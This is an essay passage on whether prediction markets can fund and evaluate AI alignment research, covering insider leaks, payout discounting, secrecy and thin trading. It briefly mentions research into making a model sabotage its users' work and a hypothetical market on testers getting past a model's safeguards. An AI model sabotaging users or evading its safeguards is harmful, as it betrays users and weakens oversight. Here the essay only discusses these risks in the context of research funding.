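Inside information from the field has already leaked through a market. In 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Manifold's newsletter, AI researchers revealed the statement's existence through a market more than a week early, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement, asked the site to delete the market. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* quotes one trader who had signed the statement and heard when it would appear. She stayed up until two in the morning, refreshing the page, and bet as soon as the statement was public.

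Leaks like these make prices more accurate, so a funder might welcome them. Traders who control the result are a greater danger. Alignment has more such traders than other small fields do when success means adoption by a company or a government body. Insiders have much less influence if success means a score on a public test that anyone can rerun.

### Waiting for a payout in a changing world

People who expect AI to transform the economy soon have an extra reason to ignore long-term bets. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 5% chance each year that her winnings will become useless, because of a catastrophe, confiscation or such abundance that she no longer needs money. Ignoring ordinary interest, a five-cent profit is then worth about 4.5 cents to her if it arrives in two years, but only about three cents if it arrives in ten.

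If this chance has nothing to do with the question, it discourages trading without distorting the price. For a very ambitious research programme, the two may be connected. Imagine a trader who gives a programme a 30% chance of solving alignment. She thinks her money will still be useful with a probability of 90% if it succeeds and 50% if it fails. The contract's fair price for her is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.44.

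A funder who read this as a 44% chance of success would be far too optimistic. A market on an ordinary grant has almost no such bias, because one project's success hardly changes what money will be worth.

Plans also go out of date quickly. Geodesic has already moved from experiments on the whole first stage of training to experiments on later stages, which let it use larger models and are easier for AI companies to adopt. A market tied to the original plan might have measured work that Geodesic no longer thought worth doing.

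But rapid change also makes funders want results sooner, which helps a market. The MARS projects lasted under three months, and every outcome will be due within two years of the betting. Traders in Holzmeister and colleagues' replication market waited about that long, and a grant in basic science may need ten years. So delay is a smaller problem for short experiments on current models than for most research, and a bigger one for theory that may take a decade to prove useful.

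### Results that are unsafe to publish

A market works best when traders can read the proposal and check the result. But some alignment research, such as a reliable method for making a model sabotage its users' work, is risky to share. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* notes that markets can leak dangerous information, and that people may behave worse if they know others will find out what they do.

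If a contract on "testers find a way past this model's safeguards" jumps from 20% to 90%, an attacker learns that a way exists but not what it is. That may still be enough to make searching worthwhile. A funder could restrict trading to a few cleared researchers and have a trusted judge settle the bets in private, but that would leave fewer traders in a field that already has few.

Secrecy also limits virologists and nuclear physicists, so the problem isn't unique to alignment. It is worst for tests of dangerous abilities and for work inside companies on unreleased models. Geodesic stayed independent partly so that it could publish its methods in full, and secrecy is no more of a problem for research like that than it is in psychology or economics.

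### A community used to forecasting

Alignment researchers need less persuading than most scientists to try a market. When Geodesic announced its trial, a Manifold administrator promoted it, and one user built a website for viewing conditional markets. Others created a related market on conference acceptances, found the flaw in the averaging rule and raised the question of randomisation. The planned market on British philosophy departments, by contrast, had recruited nobody. A reader of the 2022 post thought alignment researchers should routinely bet thousands of dollars on relevant questions.

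Even when people are eager to open markets, few people may trade in them. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* concerned a well-known team at a famous company, and attracted 163 traders before its creator ruled that the answer was no. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* concerned a technical theory that few people understand. A copy of that market showed five traders, who had exchanged 51 units of play money. LessWrong has Manifold markets on whether individual posts will reach the top fifty in its annual review, and several drew five to nine traders each.

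The annual review would be a better measure for Geodesic's purposes than upvotes in the first month, because its voters have had time to see whether a post was useful. But for an obscure proposal, a funder would probably still have to pay people to read it closely, as in any other science.
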